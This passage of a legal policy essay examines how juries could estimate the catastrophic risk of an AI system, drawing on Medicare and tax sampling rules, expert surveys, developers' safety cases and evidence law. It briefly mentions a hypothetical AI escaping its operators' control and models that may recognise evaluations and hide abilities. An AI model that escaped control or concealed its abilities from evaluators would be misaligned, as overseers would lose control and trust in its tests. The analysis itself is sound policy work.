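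The particular number is partly a convention. In its guide to calculating what happens when a reactor loses coolant, the NRC accepts a 95% probability that the plant stays within its limits, and says it chose 95% mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice. It also asks for realistic models, with the uncertainty calculated separately, rather than models with caution built into every step. The staff expected realistic calculations to reduce the overall risk from small leaks by giving operators better guidelines. A jury could likewise estimate the risk as accurately as it can and make any allowance for doubt in a separate, visible step.

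These rules also protect the public by requiring an applicant to show that its reactor is safe even on a pessimistic view of the evidence. A lower-bound award would instead charge the company based on an optimistic view of how dangerous its system was.

### Medicare and tax audits

The best support for using the lower bound comes from Medicare, which applies one to a sum of money. When a doctor or hospital may have overbilled the program, contractors often check a sample of claims and estimate the total overpayment from it. Under the *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2023) from CMS, the federal agency that runs the program, the contractor should in most situations demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the total.

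Suppose a hospital submitted 100,000 claims. A contractor checks 100 of them and finds an average overpayment of $50, with a standard deviation of $100. The best estimate of the total is $5 million, and its standard error is $1 million. The lower limit is

$5 million − (1.28 × $1 million) ≈ $3.7 million.

If the contractor had checked 1,600 claims and found the same average and spread, the standard error would be $250,000 and the lower limit about $4.7 million.

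CMS gives two reasons for the rule. The rule favors the provider, since the demand is very likely to be less than the true overpayment. It also lets the government recover a reasonable sum without the precision it might need to defend the best estimate. Contractors may demand the best estimate if they have achieved high precision and have sound statistical reasons.

The recovery also has two stages, much like a punitive damages claim. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) explains that a contractor must normally find a sustained or high level of payment error before it can project a sample onto all the claims. An error rate of 50% or more in an earlier review would be enough, and so would a history of similar billing problems. So a provider gets both a preliminary finding and a cautious estimate of the overpayment, which is more protection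 than a company would have under the mixed rule.

A court should be slow to copy this rule for catastrophic risk. In the hospital example, the government gives up about a quarter of its best estimate by using the lower limit, and it can regain most of that by checking more claims. In the lognormal case, a 90% lower limit would reduce the award from $2.7 billion to about $170 million, a loss of 94%, and the plaintiffs could not regain that money by sampling more catastrophes. Medicare is also recovering money it should never have paid, so its rule doesn't have to give anybody the right incentive to avoid a disaster.

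Tax law puts the burden of imprecision on the taxpayer. A company with too many transactions to check may be able to support a deduction with a sample. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2011-42* (2011) requires it to use whichever 95% one-sided confidence limit benefits it least, unless the estimate is precise enough. If the sampling error is 10% of the estimate or less, the company may claim the best estimate. If the error is between 10% and 15%, the company claims an amount between the best estimate and that confidence limit.

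For example, suppose a company estimates a deduction of $10 million from a sample, with a lower limit of $8.8 million. The sampling error is $1.2 million, or 12% of the estimate, which is two fifths of the way from 10% to 15%. The company therefore gives up two fifths of the $1.2 million and deducts $9.52 million. The IRS presents this rule as a condition for accepting an estimate as adequate support for a tax return, and does not explain why it chose the unfavorable limit.

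Medicare's rule helps the private party and the tax rule hurts it, but both count a sample's imprecision against the party that drew it. The government chooses how many Medicare claims to check, and the taxpayer chooses how many transactions, so either can get a better result by checking more.

In AI cases, that principle can count against either side. Plaintiffs who offer a vague estimate when they could have obtained a better one have a weak claim to the average. But the developer is usually the one who can test the system, keep its logs and study its failures, and a developer who chose not to has no claim to a lower bound. CMS already has a rule of this kind, under which the contractor counts a sampled claim as an improper payment if the provider does not produce the records for it.

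## Proving the catastrophic risk of an AI system

Plaintiffs who sued an AI developer today would have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. They could offer surveys of experts, models that divide a disaster into steps, the developer's safety assessments, and logs and test results from the system that failed. Published estimates of the risk vary enormously, and most concern AI in general, whereas a court needs to know how much risk one company added by deploying one system.

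### Expert surveys

In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons, and revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24, assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual.

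The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower figures from its panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. For an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about human-caused epidemics.

| Survey | Event | Probability |
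|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI with dangerous capabilities causes over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | the same | 1% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemics | a human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists (medians) |

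Much of the gap comes from the definitions. A single hurricane can meet a threshold of $100 billion in damage, while a threshold of a tenth of humanity means about 800 million deaths. A few very high answers also raise an average but have little effect on a median. A judge would have to specify the harm before anyone could compare two experts' figures.

The 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval measures uncertainty about the panel's average. It doesn't show how far the experts disagreed, or how wrong they might all be, so a plaintiff's lawyer would be wrong to call 16.9% a lower bound on the risk. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

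One expert's stated range is also likely to be too narrow for a jury to adopt. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. Suppose a witness gives a median of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the same split held for catastrophic risk on a logarithmic scale, including the disagreement between experts would widen that range to about 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 38. The probability that the risk has a 75% chance of exceeding would fall from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 3,800.

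### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet score these forecasts of catastrophe, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in October 2026 and found that most people had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

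An earlier tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

Some forecasts were about right or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on a very hard mathematics test but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in their own very aggressive scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

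The epidemic study offers some evidence that experts underestimate catastrophic risk too. Most of its participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own figures, then, the yearly risk was closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But this kind of mistake matters less at a trial, because a developer can measure what its system can do. The court needs to know how likely a disaster was *given* those abilities and a particular defect, and nobody has a track record of estimating that probability.

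AI forecasters don't yet solve this problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge.

### The risk that one company added

*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at 10% without proper safeguards, while calling current risks low. The two statements are consistent because the 10% covers every system that anyone may build in the coming years, while "low" refers to the systems that exist now. Weil made the same distinction in the AXRP interview, where he said a court should not ask for the "global probability" of extinction.

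The chance that one deployment causes a catastrophe cannot exceed the chance that AI causes one at all, so general estimates limit what an expert can say. An expert who accepts the 0.08% estimate (1 in 1,250) cannot also testify that an ordinary release carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of the same disaster by the same date. The limit is higher for smaller disasters. It may not apply once the expert learns of a serious defect, since the survey respondents did not know about it.

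The epidemic study is closer to what a court needs, because it compares the risk with and without a particular AI capability. The difference is 1.2 percentage points a year. But if three other companies already offer that capability, a fourth release probably adds much less risk.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

The most detailed attempt to measure how much AI adds to a risk concerns cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models that multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance that each attack succeeds and the damage it causes. The models link these quantities to an AI system's scores on two hacking tests. For a ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess for each quantity, its lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that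 range. They then met to discuss their answers and gave a second set.

The researchers also had a language model play five experts. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were so skewed that their average lay above the entire middle half of the estimates. The lower bound at 75% is the bottom of that middle half, so choosing between the average and the lower bound would matter a great deal here too. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports more encouraging results for simulated panels, with accurate and calibrated estimates in three benchmarks and three reproduced expert studies.

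Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and any defense lawyer would quote that advice to the jury. Their models also estimate yearly losses from crime, not the chance of a catastrophe. But the method could be adapted, and a hypothetical example shows what would happen to the uncertainty.

Suppose a catastrophe required an AI system to escape its operators' control, then to gain access to something dangerous, and then to do its damage before anyone stopped it. An expert's median for each step, assuming the previous steps have happened, is 10%, with a 90% range from a third of that to three times that. The median for the whole sequence is

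10% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 1,000.

If each estimate follows a lognormal curve, the results are:

| | 90% range | Lower bound at 75% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 3.3% to 30% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Three steps, unrelated errors | 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 150 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 510 |
| Three steps, shared errors | 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 130 |

Errors are shared when an expert who is too pessimistic about one step is equally pessimistic about the others. Some sharing seems likely, because every step depends on how capable the system is. For a single step, the lower bound is 64% of the median. For three steps, it is 46% if the errors are unrelated and 26% if they are shared. As the lower bound falls, the average rises well above the median.

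The jury should apply the lower bound once, to the final figure. If it multiplied the cautious 6.4% for each step, it would get 1 in 3,900 even when the errors were unrelated, which allows too much for doubt in the company's favor. Lawyers should also ask for the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened, because a system clever enough to escape may be unusually good at the rest. If each later step had a 50% chance once the system had escaped, the risk would be 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% from multiplying three 10% chances.

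### Developers' own assessments

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a confidence level on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold. To be 95% confident of the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The researchers doubted that developers could reach such levels.

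Barrett and colleagues also separate the probability inside a claim, such as "the chance of serious harm is no more than 1%", from confidence in the claim, much as the Washington Supreme Court did in *Brooks*. But a safety case tries to show that the risk was below some value, so plaintiffs don't prove that the risk was above that value just by showing that the safety case fails. For example, a developer that was only 60% sure its risk was under 1 in 1,000 should have assigned a 40% probability to the risk being higher, which is well short of 75%.

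In practice, developers may state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its main claims with terms such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A jury can't multiply "low" by $1 trillion, and all three values in the invented case, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, could arguably count as low.

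METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these assessments. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a review of sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Plaintiffs suing over an accident could point out that the model no longer had that record.

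Outside reviewers may see less evidence than a court could. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Plaintiffs can demand logs, messages and test results before a trial, and an expert who studied them could give a much better estimate of the risk than any survey.

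### Whether a judge would admit the estimate

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts, and many states have similar rules. The version in force since December 2023 requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects "a reliable application" of those methods to the case. The drafters wanted to correct judges who had been leaving doubts about these requirements to the jury.

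The plaintiffs need only a preponderance of the evidence to get an expert admitted, even if their claim needs clear and convincing evidence. But the higher standard can still defeat the claim before the verdict. Under the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, a federal judge deciding whether a claim should go to trial must ask whether a reasonable jury could find it proved to the standard that will apply at trial.

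A survey about AI in general should fail Rule 702 if the plaintiffs offer it as the risk of one system. An estimate in steps would have a better chance if the expert drew each probability from the system's logs and tests, gave reasons for it, and showed how the total changes with the assumptions. The main weakness is that nobody knows the method's error rate, which is one of the factors the Supreme Court told judges to consider in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Those factors are flexible, so this need not be fatal. (The court had been more lenient about psychiatrists' predictions in *Barefoot*, but that was ten years before *Daubert*.)

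Many judges would probably let an expert explain how the failure could have spread and what might have stopped it, but exclude a single figure such as 0.2%. The explanation alone might be enough for a jury to find a risk extreme, at least where the law doesn't require statistics, but it would not be enough to calculate an award under Weil's formula.

### Combining experts who disagree

Weil expects "dueling experts" at these trials. Suppose the company's expert puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, the plaintiffs' expert puts it at 1 in 100, and the jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the plaintiffs' expert is right. If the jurors adopt the more credible expert's figure, they will find that the risk exceeded 1 in 1,000, even though they are only 60% sure that it did. They will have applied the "more likely than not" standard instead of the clear and convincing standard, probably without anyone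 noticing.

The average of the two figures, weighted by the jury's beliefs, is about 1 in 170. That is the right number for setting an amount meant to deter, but it is misleading for a threshold finding, because jurors who treated 1 in 170 as the known risk would be certain that it exceeded 1 in 1,000. They should keep both opinions, with their weights, until they know which question they are answering. Murray and colleagues do something similar by drawing each simulated result from a single expert's estimates, so that the final distribution preserves the disagreement.

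It is hard to know how much weight to give each expert. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. But the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, which is a good reason to consult more than one person. The median of two hired witnesses' estimates has no such advantage, because each side chooses someone whose opinion helps it. Federal judges can appoint neutral experts, and could ask several to study the confidential evidence and run a small Delphi study on this one system.

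### The reward for not testing

Better estimates would require the developer to test its system and keep the results. A lower bound discourages testing when the risk sets the award, and it can also discourage testing when the jury only decides whether the risk passed a threshold. In the invented case, the jury is 70% sure that the risk reached 1 in 1,000, so the company wins. If the company had run a test that revealed the true risk, the result would have had a 70% chance of proving the plaintiffs' case. Plaintiffs also usually have to prove that the company knew of the risk, and testing creates that knowledge.

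The incentive reverses when the danger is more obvious. If a jury would be 80% sure of the danger without any test, the company would lose for certain, and a test would give it a 20% chance of winning. Raising the standard of proof increases the number of cases in which a company is better off not testing.

One reply is to let the jury draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have it. In federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if a party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A test that nobody ran left no records to lose. Jurors can still reason informally about why a company avoided a cheap test. Suppose companies with 1-in-100,000 systems skip it 20% of the time, and companies with more dangerous systems skip it 40% of the time because they fear the result.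 The jury's confidence should then rise from 70% to about 82%, and the plaintiffs win. But if the company had no suspicions, its failure to test is not evidence about the risk.

A legal duty to test and keep records doesn't depend on guessing at motives. Legislators could also specify what a jury should assume if a developer ignores the duty. The duty would cover dangers that produce no smaller accidents first. Weil (2024) admits in *The limits of liability* that the punitive damages he proposes cannot deter these. But a company can pass the required tests and stop looking for dangers. The tests may also miss the danger, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may underestimate how often its models recognize evaluations and how strong their hidden abilities are.

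Using the average when the jury sets an amount keeps a company from benefiting from its ignorance. It also gives the company a reason to test, provided that it can fix what it finds before release. It helps with a threshold finding only if legislators rewrite the threshold, for example by prohibiting the release of a system whose average risk, on the evidence a careful developer would have had, was at least 1 in 1,000. Plaintiffs would have to prove what that evidence was and what it implied, but a wide spread would no longer protect the company. Without such a change, the best protection seems to be a duty to test, with an inference against developers who ignore it.

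None of these rules should punish candor. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A plaintiff's lawyer would welcome such an admission, and a company that expected to gain from silence would be less likely to make it.

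Developers have the opposite worry, that plaintiffs will win enormous sums on speculation. After any accident, plaintiffs could look for a witness who thinks disaster was likely, since one extreme estimate can triple an award based on the average estimate. A company might settle a weak claim to avoid the risk of a huge award. Weil replies that noisy juries are tolerable if they aren't biased, but this is not fully convincing. Plaintiffs choose which accidents to sue over and which experts to call, and forecasters have often made the same mistakes about AI. If everyone's estimates are too high, or too low, the errors won't cancel out over many trials.

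Judges can limit speculation by requiring each step of an estimate to rest on evidence about the system that failed. But they should be careful about demanding precision. If a judge excludes every imprecise estimate, the jury will in effect set the catastrophic risk at zero, though the typical expert in these surveys put it above zero.
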